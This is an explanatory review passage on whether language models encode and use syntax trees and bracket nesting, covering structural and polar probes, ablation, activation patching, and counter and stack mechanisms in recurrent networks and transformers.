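# How Language Models Represent Syntax Trees and Bracket Nesting, and Whether They Use Them

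## Trees, brackets and the difference between storing structure and using it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, but sentences and computer code are nested, with phrases inside phrases and brackets inside brackets. Which tokens can come next often depends on something much earlier in the sequence, or several levels up in the nesting, rather than on the previous token. Ordinary training does not label the nesting, so a model that needs this structure has to work it out from the sequence.

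Researchers have looked for such diagrams in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on its way from input to prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2015 and 2016, people inspecting recurrent networks (an older design) by hand found single neurons that tracked brackets, quotation marks and syntactic structure. Many more such findings followed. It is harder to determine whether the models use the structure.

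### A sentence as a tree

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet rust", the verb is "rust" and not "rusts" because "keys" is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb but doesn't affect its form.

A dependency tree captures this by linking each word to the one word it depends on, called its head. Only one word, the root, has no head. Here "rust" is the root, and "keys" depends on it as its subject. "Cabinet" depends on "keys" because it specifies which keys. The first "The" depends on "keys", while "to" and the second "the" depend on "cabinet".

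Linear distance is how many positions apart two words are in a sentence. Tree distance is the number of links on the path between them in the sentence's syntax tree.

| Word | Linear distance to "rust" | Tree distance to "rust" | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 5 | 2 | The – keys – rust |
| keys | 4 | 1 | keys – rust |
| to | 3 | 3 | to – cabinet – keys – rust |
| the | 2 | 3 | the – cabinet – keys – rust |
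| cabinet | 1 | 2 | cabinet – keys – rust |

So "cabinet" is right next to the verb in the sentence but two links from it in the tree, while "keys" is four words away but only one link. These links follow Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme that *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) uses for its definitions. A scheme that attached "cabinet" to "to" instead would put it three links from the verb. When someone reports finding "the" syntax tree in a model, that tree follows a convention chosen by linguists.

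The example of the keys and the cabinet comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which used subject–verb agreement to test whether a network had learned sentence structure. The obvious shortcut is to match the verb to the most recent noun, and shortcuts like this often work in real text. Linzen and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural, and it erred on 0.83% of their Wikipedia examples. A second network, given only the common nouns in order, still erred on just 4.2%.

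The difference showed up when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it had the opposite number from the subject, as "cabinet" does here. On those sentences the nouns-only network failed 46.4% of the time and the full network about 6%. A high overall score on agreement is therefore weak evidence of anything tree-like, and the relevant test is accuracy on sentences with attractors. Even there, a mistake doesn't prove that the structure is missing, because people have syntax and also let the verb agree with the wrong noun. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) examines this effect across languages.

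### Brackets, counters and stacks

Brackets are simpler to study than natural language because they have no meanings or competing annotation schemes, and anyone can compute the right answer. A Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced bracket strings. Dyck-k has k types of bracket, and a bounded Dyck language also has a maximum nesting depth.

Nesting depth is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed at a given point, which is simply openers so far minus closers so far. A stack is an ordered record of those open brackets, last in and first out. Each opener goes on the top, and each closer removes the top one, which has to be of the same type. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, use the string ([{}]) as their example. Read from left to right, with the top of the stack written last, it goes like this:

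| Bracket read | Depth afterwards | Stack afterwards | Closer now needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | ( | ) |
| [ | 2 | ([ | ] |
| { | 3 | ([{ | } |
| } | 2 | ([ | ] |
| ] | 1 | ( | ) |
| ) | 0 | empty | none |

With only one type of bracket, a counter can replace the stack. It goes up by one at each opener and down by one at each closer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives two conditions for a balanced string: the count never drops below zero, and it ends at zero. The string `(())` meets both. The count for `())(()` also ends at zero, but it drops to −1 at the third bracket, so the string is unbalanced whatever follows.

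With a second type of bracket, counting depth is no longer enough to determine which closing bracket must come next. The depth is 2 after both `([` and `[(`, but the next closer must be square in the first case and round in the second.

Checking that brackets of several types are properly nested requires tracking the order in which they opened, so one counter per type is not enough. The counters would hold the same values after ([ as after [(, since both leave one round and one square bracket open. A machine that used only these counters would also accept the crossed string ([)], because each type balances when taken alone. The language that allows such crossings is called Shuffle-Dyck, and *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) notes that k counters are enough to recognise it for k bracket types.

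The shortfall in the counters' memory grows quickly with input length. Ten openers of two types can come in 1,024 orders, each of which needs a different sequence of closers. A pair of counters can distinguish only 11 cases, because it records only how many of the ten are round brackets, from zero to ten. Merrill (2021) states the general result in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*. The number of memory states available to a counter machine grows polynomially with input length, while two or more bracket types require exponentially many.

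The height of a stack is the nesting depth, but a counter records the depth without recording what is on the stack. A depth signal inside a model could therefore come from either a stack or a bare counter.

Merrill cites a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger that connects bracket strings to all context-free languages, whose grammars can build phrases inside phrases. Any such language can be produced by taking a Dyck language of balanced brackets, keeping the strings that pass a check needing only finite memory, and relabelling the symbols. Some English constructions nest like brackets. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", a test sentence from Diego-Simón and colleagues, three nouns open and three verbs close them in reverse order: the fox protects, the cat chases, and the mouse moves.

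It is also close to unreadable. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, cite corpus work in which this kind of embedding rarely goes deeper than three levels, and argue that bounded Dyck languages are a more realistic model of human language. Limiting the depth makes the number of possible stacks finite, so a network could in principle process these languages without a memory that grows with the string.

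### How a transformer carries information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token. A recurrent network instead compresses everything it has read into one state of fixed size, which it updates token by token. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) stresses this difference. A recurrent network must keep its record of open brackets in that single state, whereas a transformer can leave each bracket's vector where it is and look back at it.

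The vector at each token position is the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and then every layer reads it and adds something to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), and with h for the vector its work comes to two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

By the last layer, the vector is the original token representation plus everything the layers have added, and the model turns that sum into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer writes there until a later layer removes it.

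The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention can move information between tokens. An attention head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

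In the keys example, an early layer could add the information that "keys" is a plural noun to the vector at that token. Several tokens later, the model must predict the verb from the vector at "cabinet". A head in a later layer, with a query that matches nouns without a verb so far, could give most of its weight to "keys" and copy "plural" to "cabinet". The layers above would then make "rust" more likely than "rusts". Similarly, for brackets, one layer could compute the nesting depth and the next could use it to find the opener that needs closing. The architecture permits both mechanisms, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses them.

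*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why training would put information at "keys" that is useful at the verb. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because later predictions will need it, even though it is irrelevant to the current prediction. With "breadcrumbs", the information is useful for predicting the next token anyway, and it happens to help with later predictions too.

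Their test is to train a "myopic" model, blocking the training signal from later predictions to the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the model can't learn to pre-cache. This made small models only slightly worse, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation (features that help the current prediction also happen to help later ones), but the gap grew with scale. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) applied the test to tiny models trained on children's stories. The myopic models predicted text much worse than normal models (a loss of 3.29 against 2.53), but parts of speech and dependency labels were about as easy to read from their activations. Models apparently learn simple syntax because it helps predict the next word.

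Code may be different. Rofin and colleagues deleted features one at a time from Gemma 2, a pretrained model from Google, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on all later ones. Features related to code and other formal text were common both among those that mattered almost entirely for the next token and among those that mattered almost entirely for later tokens.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

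Information written to the residual stream persists by default, so the stream can hold material that no later layer reads. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one example. Whether a structure is present and whether the model uses it are therefore separate questions that require different tools.

A probe is a small model, often a linear map plus a constant, trained to predict a property from another model's activations. For example, a probe for nesting depth should return 3 when given the vector at the { in ([{}]). If the probe succeeds on strings it was not trained on, the property is decodable. That alone does not show that the model uses the property, and the probe may be detecting something correlated with it, as word frequency is with part of speech.

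Ablation means removing a component or a direction from the activations during a run to see what the model can no longer do. For example, a researcher could delete the direction along which a probe reads depth, then check whether the model still closes ([ with a square bracket. For a single direction w, the deletion replaces each vector h with h − (h·w / |w|²) w, which removes the part of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. Other versions set a whole component's output to zero or to its average.

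Ablation can overstate or understate how much a model relies on depth. The deletion may remove other information too, or push the network into a state it never reaches in normal operation, and then the damage is weak evidence that the model uses depth. Ablation may also have no effect because the model holds a second copy elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the head that normally does the job. In one study they cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked far less important than it was.

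Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to see which of them carry the relevant information. For example, researchers can save the vector at "keys" while the model processes "The keys to the cabinet", paste it over the vector at "key" in "The key to the cabinet", and check whether "rust" becomes more probable than "rusts". The two inputs differ in only one respect, so the patch changes only that. Patching is therefore more precise than deletion, but it can only find components that respond to the chosen difference.

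The direction of copying matters too. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the results can differ. If the output needs both components A and B, breaking either one ruins the answer, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the answer, but breaking only one has no effect. The claim that a model uses depth can therefore pass one test and fail the other, even when both are done correctly.

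Researchers have drawn three conclusions from the results of these tools. Some hold that activations encode syntax trees in such a way that, after a suitable linear map (the structural probe), squared distances between word vectors approximate distances in the tree. Others hold that models trained on brackets and code count the open brackets or keep a stack of them, because matching brackets requires it. The sceptical view, which Sharma and colleagues defend for small transformers trained on brackets, is that a model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations.

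## The view that syntax trees are laid out in a model's activations

The case for this view starts with Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They found that one linear map, the same for every sentence, turns a model's word vectors into something close to a syntax tree. They mainly studied BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. Unlike the transformers described so far, BERT takes in the words on both sides of each position. They also tested ELMo, a slightly older recurrent model. Neither model had been trained on syntax trees.

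In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an informal account of the work, Hewitt explains why such a model might learn trees anyway. In the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the chef has run out of food, even though the sentence contains the string "the store was out of food". Predicting the next sentence well depends on this, because the chef will probably stock up and go back to the restaurant rather than look for another store. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

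In *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly that a model trained only to predict hidden words learns major aspects of syntactic structure. Engineers had mostly taught parsers this structure from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with hand-labelled trees.

### The structural probe, step by step

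Call the vector for word i at some layer h_i. (If the model splits a word into pieces, the probe uses the average of their vectors.) These vectors also carry meaning, position and much else, so the raw distance between two of them says little about syntax. The probe therefore applies a matrix B, which can stretch some directions and flatten others, and measures the squared distance afterwards:

d_B(i, j)² = |B(h_i − h_j)|²

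Training adjusts B so that this number comes close to the tree distance d_T(i, j). For a sentence of n words, the loss is

(1/n²) Σ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|

with the sum over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² stops long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating. The language model itself stays frozen, and B is all that the probe learns.

To get a tree out of the distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. Consider "Keys often rust outdoors", where the other three words all depend on "rust". Suppose the probe returns these invented squared distances for a sentence it was not trained on:

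| Pair | Tree distance | Probe's squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| often – rust | 1 | 0.9 |
| outdoors – rust | 1 | 1.1 |
| keys – rust | 1 | 1.3 |
| keys – often | 2 | 1.8 |
| often – outdoors | 2 | 1.9 |
| keys – outdoors | 2 | 2.2 |

None of the numbers is exact, but the three shortest links connect all four words and form the correct tree. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that the reconstructed tree contains, is 100%. If the distance between "keys" and "often" had been 1.2, the spanning tree would have joined those two words and left out the link from "keys" to "rust". It would then have contained two of the three true links, and the UUAS would have been 67%.

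Distances are symmetric, so they can't show which of two linked words is the head. A companion probe learns its own matrix B so that the squared length |Bh_i|² approximates word i's depth in the tree, which is the number of links between it and the root. The shallower of two linked words is the head.

The argument depends on the probe being simple. B acts on each word's vector separately and stays the same for every sentence, so it cannot compare words, search through possible parses or apply a rule. Whatever relates "chef" to "was" must already be in the two vectors. Hewitt and Manning accept that a neural-network probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that all pairs of words in a sentence are the right distance apart in one shared space.

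### How well it works

They trained the probes on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank and scored them on held-out sentences. The last column gives the rank correlation between true and predicted distances across all pairs of words.

| Vectors | UUAS | Root found | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3% | 0.44 |
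| Average of those vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3% | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of them | 59.8 | 64.4% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4% | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1% | 0.87 |

The score of 82.5% is less impressive when compared with the baselines. Linking each word to the next recovers 48.9% of the links, because about half of all links in this text join neighbouring words. A network with random weights scores 59.8%, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT-large closes a bit more than half of the gap between the random network's score and a perfect one.

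The untrained baseline is also a slightly imperfect comparison for BERT, because it is ELMo's recurrent layer with random weights, which is a different kind of network. It matches ELMo in capacity, so the comparison with ELMo is direct, and training accounts for 17 points.

The syntactic part of the space is small. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but the probe did no better when B mapped them to more than 64 or 128 dimensions. Its performance levelled off at about the same size for BERT-base and ELMo. Hewitt and Manning noted this similarity as a curiosity but didn't explain it.

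If the geometry is real, it could also explain subject–verb agreement. The right noun would be the one closest to the verb in the mapped space, however many attractors stand between them. Hewitt plotted four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The reconstructed trees had errors (one attached "the" to a verb), but the subject and verb stayed close. These four sentences are only an illustration, and the problem was easier than predicting the verb because BERT already had the verb in its input.

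### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it fitted better, but left open why it did. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical explanation.

Ordinary straight-line distances between points can't match the distances in a syntax tree if any word is linked to three or more others. In "Keys often rust outdoors", "keys", "often" and "outdoors" are each one link from "rust" and two links from each other. For the distances to match, "rust" would have to lie exactly halfway between "keys" and "often", and also exactly halfway between "keys" and "outdoors". That would put "often" and "outdoors" at the same point, even though they are two links apart in the tree.

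With squared distances it goes away. Put the root at the origin and give every link its own perpendicular direction, one unit long:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| rust | (0, 0, 0) |
| keys | (1, 0, 0) |
| often | (0, 1, 0) |
| outdoors | (0, 0, 1) |

The squared distance from "rust" to "keys" is 1. The difference between "keys" and "often" is (1, −1, 0), so their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The other two pairs of dependents also have a squared distance of 2. The squared distances for all six pairs match the distances in the tree.

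The squared distance also matches the number of links on longer paths. Adding "old" in front of "keys" adds a fourth direction, and "old" sits one step from "keys" along it, at (1, 0, 0, 1). "Outdoors" is now at (0, 0, 1, 0). The difference between "old" and "outdoors" is (1, 0, −1, 1), with squared length 3, and the path between them, through "keys" and "rust", has three links. A path of m links consists of m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between its ends is m. The squared length of each word's own vector also equals its depth in the tree, which is the property the depth probe tests for.

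A tree of n words needs n − 1 dimensions for this, so a 50-word sentence would fit in 64 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues also prove that for any power below 2, some tree can't be embedded.

A model would not need to reserve a separate direction for each link. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so placing each word at its head's position plus a random unit step gives approximately the right distances between all pairs. This construction uses only local information, the head of each word. Hewitt and Manning emphasize that the probe recovers the distances between all pairs, and treat this as a global property of the space. The construction suggests that much of this global property could come from getting the individual links right.

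BERT's geometry only roughly matches this ideal. Every link should have a squared length of 1, but Coenen and colleagues found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5 in BERT-large, depending on the grammatical relation. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. The researchers suggest that BERT's version of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks, though a link's length might also reflect something non-syntactic, such as how far apart the words usually are in a sentence.

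### Reading the type of link from its direction

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances, since both nouns are one link from the verb in both sentences. The depth probe doesn't help because both nouns have the same depth. A complete parse must also include which noun is the subject.

BERT's attention weights contain information about whether a dependency joins two words and which kind it is. Coenen and colleagues collected the attention weights between two words from every head in every layer of BERT-base and trained linear classifiers on them. The classifiers could tell whether a dependency joined the words 85.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and could pick the right one of 30 relations 71.9% of the time. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the possibility that the difference between two mapped word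 vectors also encodes the words' relation.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, built a probe around this idea. Their Polar Probe is again a single matrix B, but it has two goals. The squared length of B(h_i − h_j) should match the tree distance, as before. In addition, for pairs of directly linked words, links of the same type should point in the same direction and links of different types should be perpendicular. For two links s and s′ the second part of the loss is

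(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. To classify a new link, they compare its direction with the average direction for each type. The sign of the match shows which word is the head, because swapping head and dependent reverses the arrow.

The researchers trained the Polar Probe on the English Web Treebank (blogs, emails, reviews and similar text), using activations from BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models that predict the next word, Llama 2 and Mistral. One measure was how often two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types, with 50% expected by chance. The Polar Probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw activations 80%. The Polar Probe stayed at 50% on a language model with random weights, so the probe can't create the pattern by itself.

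Diego-Simón and colleagues think the 80% for raw activations arises because words of the same part of speech cluster together. A determiner link always runs between a noun and a word like "the", so its direction is fairly predictable from the two word classes. This clustering may also explain some of the Polar Probe's success, but it can't separate subjects from objects, since both are typically nouns attached to verbs.

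A stricter measure is the labelled attachment score, the share of links with both the correct head and the correct type. At layer 16 the Polar Probe scored 70.2 on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama 2 and 60.6 on Mistral. On Llama 2 its score was around 90% higher than the structural probe's. The UUAS did not improve, and 128 dimensions were again enough. In test sentences like "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", the words of the main clause were in nearly the same places as in the short version, "The book fascinates my teacher".

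The probe's requirements for distance and link type conflict in some sentences. In "big old key", both adjectives depend on the noun by the same type of link. If both links have length 1 and point the same way, "big" and "old" end up at the same point, at distance 0, but the tree puts them two links apart. So no polar code can represent both distance and type perfectly in every sentence. The scores support an approximate code that is good enough to recover most links and their types in English.

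### Other probes, and what they change

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the structural probe's matrix B and distance function but replaced its loss with the structured perceptron loss from the older parsing literature. This loss is the total length of the true tree's links under the current B minus the total length of the minimum spanning tree. It is zero if the spanning tree is the true tree, whatever the other distances are. The two probes have the same number of parameters, so neither is more powerful in that sense.

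On multilingual BERT, the perceptron had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher correlation between true and predicted distances in all nine.

This is because the perceptron only has to place linked words near each other and other words far apart, while the structural probe has to get the whole ranking right, with words four links apart further away than words three links apart. A good UUAS is therefore compatible with a much cruder geometry than the one Hewitt and Manning propose, and their distance correlations are better evidence for a graded geometry. But when Hall Maudslay and colleagues built trees from each probe's output and recomputed the distances along those trees, the structural probe's average advantage on distance correlation fell to 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS as the better-understood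 measure and conclude that the perceptron found more syntax in BERT.

One reviewer objected that the perceptron's training has the tree built into it, so nobody can claim that the probe discovered trees by itself. The reply was that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. This seems right, and it also applies to the Polar Probe, which learns from labelled links.

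Researchers have also tried other maps in place of B. An orthogonal probe splits B into a rotation and a separate scaling of each axis, which makes it easier to see whether syntax and word meaning use different axes. Non-linear probes score somewhat higher than linear ones, so a linear map apparently misses some of the syntactic information. But a more flexible probe is also more likely to learn the trees itself rather than find them in the activations, and other researchers devised control tasks to address this concern.

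Annotation schemes also differ in the trees they assign to a sentence. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, an alternative to Universal Dependencies, links "cabinet" to "keys" through "to" rather than directly. In a comparison over 13 languages, probes on BERT and ELMo recovered the Universal Dependencies trees better. The size of this advantage correlated with differences in the shape of the trees, so it may partly reflect which trees are easier to fit into this kind of space. Hewitt and Manning had hoped to avoid disputes over such differences by using distances, since choosing a different head for a phrase changes only some of them and leaves the overall layout much the same.

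### Where in the layers the trees appear

Syntax trees are easiest to read from layers around the middle of a model. The best layer was 7 of 12 in BERT-base and 15 or 16 of 24 in BERT-large. The Polar Probe peaked at layer 16 in BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral, which is halfway through Llama 2 and Mistral.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) studies the order in which the parts of a tree appear. It distinguishes small structures, such as a subject phrase, from the large structure that links the main verb to its direct dependents. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link between "major" and "stir" belongs to a small structure, and the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the large one.

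For each layer ℓ, the method takes a weighted average of the vectors from the bottom up to ℓ, trains a structural probe on it and records the UUAS, S(ℓ), for each part of the tree. It then computes an expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

The expected layer is an average of the layers, each weighted by how much it improves the score. If the score rises from 0 to 40 at layer 1, to 80 at layer 2 and then stays flat, the expected layer is 1.5.

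Across 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, both sizes of BERT built sentences from the bottom up. Subject, object and prepositional phrases had lower expected layers, and the links around the main verb came last. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word, small and large structures had nearly the same expected layers. GPT-2 can't use words to the right, so the verb isn't available when it processes a subject. The bottom-up order may therefore be specific to models that process the whole sentence at once.

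The same study links the timing to grammatical mistakes. It tested BERT on pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. BERT-base favored the correct version in 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large in 983. The links around the main verb had tended to form too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. The paper infers from this that there is an optimal range of layers for assembling the clause.

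That is a lot to conclude from 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, especially since the two sets of failures point in opposite directions. One of the example failures, "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", contains no attractor, because both nouns are plural. And a correlation between timing and errors doesn't show that the timing caused the errors.

### Sentences with the same dependency tree

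Every result so far depends on the trees used to train the probe. Some researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by using sentences whose relevant dependency distances are identical but whose structures differ under other theories of grammar. A probe trained on dependency trees isn't trained to distinguish these sentences, so any difference it measures must come from the model's vectors.

These theories belong to generative grammar, Noam Chomsky's tradition, and mainly to its current version, Minimalism. Minimalism assumes more layers of structure than dependency grammar, including some that don't correspond to any audible word. *Evidence of Generative Syntax in LLMs* (Kennedy, 2025) used pairs like "He seemed to sleep" and "He tried to sleep". The two sentences have matching dependency trees, but in the second, "he" is also the one trying, and generative analyses give that sentence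 a larger embedded clause. The probe's distances between the main clause and the embedded one were greater for sentences like the second.

A companion study, Kennedy's *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations* (2025), used questions like "What did you see him eat", "What did you expect him to eat" and "What did you think he ate". "What" is the object of the last verb in all three, so the two words are always one link apart. In Minimalism, the embedded clause grows from the first question to the third, and so does the path from "what" to its verb. Kennedy fed 18,252 such sentences to Hewitt and Manning's own probe for layer 16 of BERT-large.

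The results tend in the predicted direction, but less clearly than the title suggests. The probe linked "what" to the right verb in only 4,034 of the sentences, and Kennedy analysed just those. The distances also grew with the number of words in between, and the effect of clause size depended on that number. In the regression, the coefficient for infinitives like "expect him to eat" is negative compared with "see him eat", and the difference becomes positive only as more words intervene. The clearest difference was between finite clauses ("he ate") and the rest. Kennedy acknowledges that BERT may encode only whether a clause is finite.

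Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, ran a tighter version on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their key measurement is between the embedded subject and its verb, which are one link apart in all three conditions:

| Question | Words measured | Words apart | Probe distance compared with the first |
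|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | him, eat | 1 | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | him, eat | 2 | larger |
| What did she think he ate? | he, ate | 1 | smaller |

Both differences held at a majority of layers in every model. They are modest, about 0.1 to 0.3 against a typical squared distance of 2 to 3, but their opposite signs are hard to explain away. The extra word "to" could explain the larger distance in the second question, but neither it nor a rule that more structure means more distance could explain the smaller distance in the third. To rule out the main verb's meaning as the cause, Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect him to eat?" with "What did she expect he ate?" The infinitive again gave the larger distance in all 13 models.

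Chen and Chin offer one possible explanation based on phases, which in Minimalism are stretches of structure that the grammar completes and closes off as a unit. On their analysis, a phase boundary separates subject and verb in both the infinitive and the finite clause, which increases the distance between them. In the finite clause, a larger phase also encloses both words, which reduces the distance. But the theory doesn't determine which effect should be stronger, and it applies to distances in a neural network only if one also assumes that words in the same phase have similar vectors. The negative sign is therefore consistent with the explanation but doesn't strictly follow from it.

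A simpler alternative explanation is that "he" and "ate" are close because a nominative subject goes with a tensed verb. The researchers tested this with activation patching, replacing the residual stream at the main verb of one question, for example "expect", with the residual stream at "think" from another. The words "him to eat" stayed the same, so their form could not explain a change.

If the model represents the embedded clause according to the verb that introduces it, inserting a finite-clause verb should bring the subject and its verb closer together and push "what" and the subject further apart. Inserting an infinitive verb should do the reverse. All four predicted shifts occurred in 8 of the 13 models, and in 11 the two distances moved in opposite directions for at least one direction of the swap. Swaps between two verbs of the same class had no consistent effect. In Qwen3-4B, inserting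 a finite-clause verb instead moved the subject and its verb apart. Chen and Chin suspect that clause length or other surface features matter more in that model.

Changing the vector at one word altered the distances between other words in later layers, which is causal evidence that the geometry depends on information the model passes between words. But Chen and Chin did not test whether patching the vector also changes the model's predictions.

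## The view that models count brackets or keep a stack

To close brackets reliably, a network must preserve in its activations, in some form, which bracket was opened last, because that determines the right closing bracket after `([` or `[(`. In this respect, the case for counters and stacks is easier to make than the case for syntax trees. It is easiest to make for recurrent networks, which can store the information only in their single state.

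### Counters in recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. Both have gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives and how much new material comes in. An LSTM updates each number c in its memory as follows, where f and i are gates and c̃ is the new material, between −1 and 1:

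c_t = f · c_{t−1} + i · c̃_t

If both gates are 1, and c̃ is +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, then c is a counter. A GRU takes a weighted average instead, using a single gate z:

h_t = z · h_{t−1} + (1 − z) · h̃_t

An average of numbers between −1 and 1 stays between −1 and 1, so a GRU with finite precision can't keep counting up.

Trained networks differed in the same way. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings of n a's followed by n b's, which is equivalent to n openers followed by n closers, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256, and plots of its activations showed that it used specific dimensions to count. The GRU failed within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n passed 38. The LSTM's counter eventually drifted because its gates don't quite reach 1. If it adds 0.99 for every a and subtracts 0.98 for every b, the count after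 a hundred of each is 1 instead of 0.

Those strings go up once and down once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, used strings whose depth rises and falls repeatedly. For this purpose they introduced the Shuffle-k languages, which are Shuffle-Dyck with k bracket types and so allow brackets of different types to cross. Their networks had to predict the full set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. After `([`, for example, the only possible closer in Dyck-2 is the square one, while Shuffle-2 allows both. They trained on strings of up to 50 brackets and then tested on strings of 52 to 100:

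| Language | Memory needed | Long strings the LSTM got right (median of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | one counter | 100% |
| Shuffle-2 | two counters | 99.35% |
| Shuffle-6 | six counters | 98.14% |
| Dyck-2 | a stack | 0.20% |

The comparison between Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 is especially informative because only the correct answers differed. The same grammar generated the strings for both, and the networks had four hidden units in both cases. In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight units each tracked the depth of one bracket type. For Dyck-1, a single unit was enough. These networks clearly learned counters rather than a stack.

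Suzgun and colleagues also trained a four-unit LSTM to supply only the last closer of a Dyck-2 string. It did this perfectly, and its memory seemed to be doing some complicated form of counting. Counting is enough for this task because only one bracket is still open at that point, so one counter per type can identify it. Closing brackets correctly is therefore evidence of a stack only if the test includes strings with several types still open.

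### How much memory a stack takes

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, worked out how large a recurrent network must be to handle k bracket types nested up to m deep. There are k^m possible stacks of height m, and each needs a different sequence of closers, so the network has to be in a different state for each. A network with d hidden units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) states. This gives

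2^(dp) ≥ k^m, and therefore d ≥ (m log₂ k) / p.

With p fixed, the memory has to grow at least in proportion to m log k. They then showed that this order of memory is enough by designing an LSTM with 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m hidden units. Its memory consists of m slots, one for each bracket that can be open at once. At an opener, the input gate lets the new bracket into only the first empty slot. At a closer, the forget gate clears the last full slot. The output gate lets through only the top bracket, and the network uses it to predict the matching closer.

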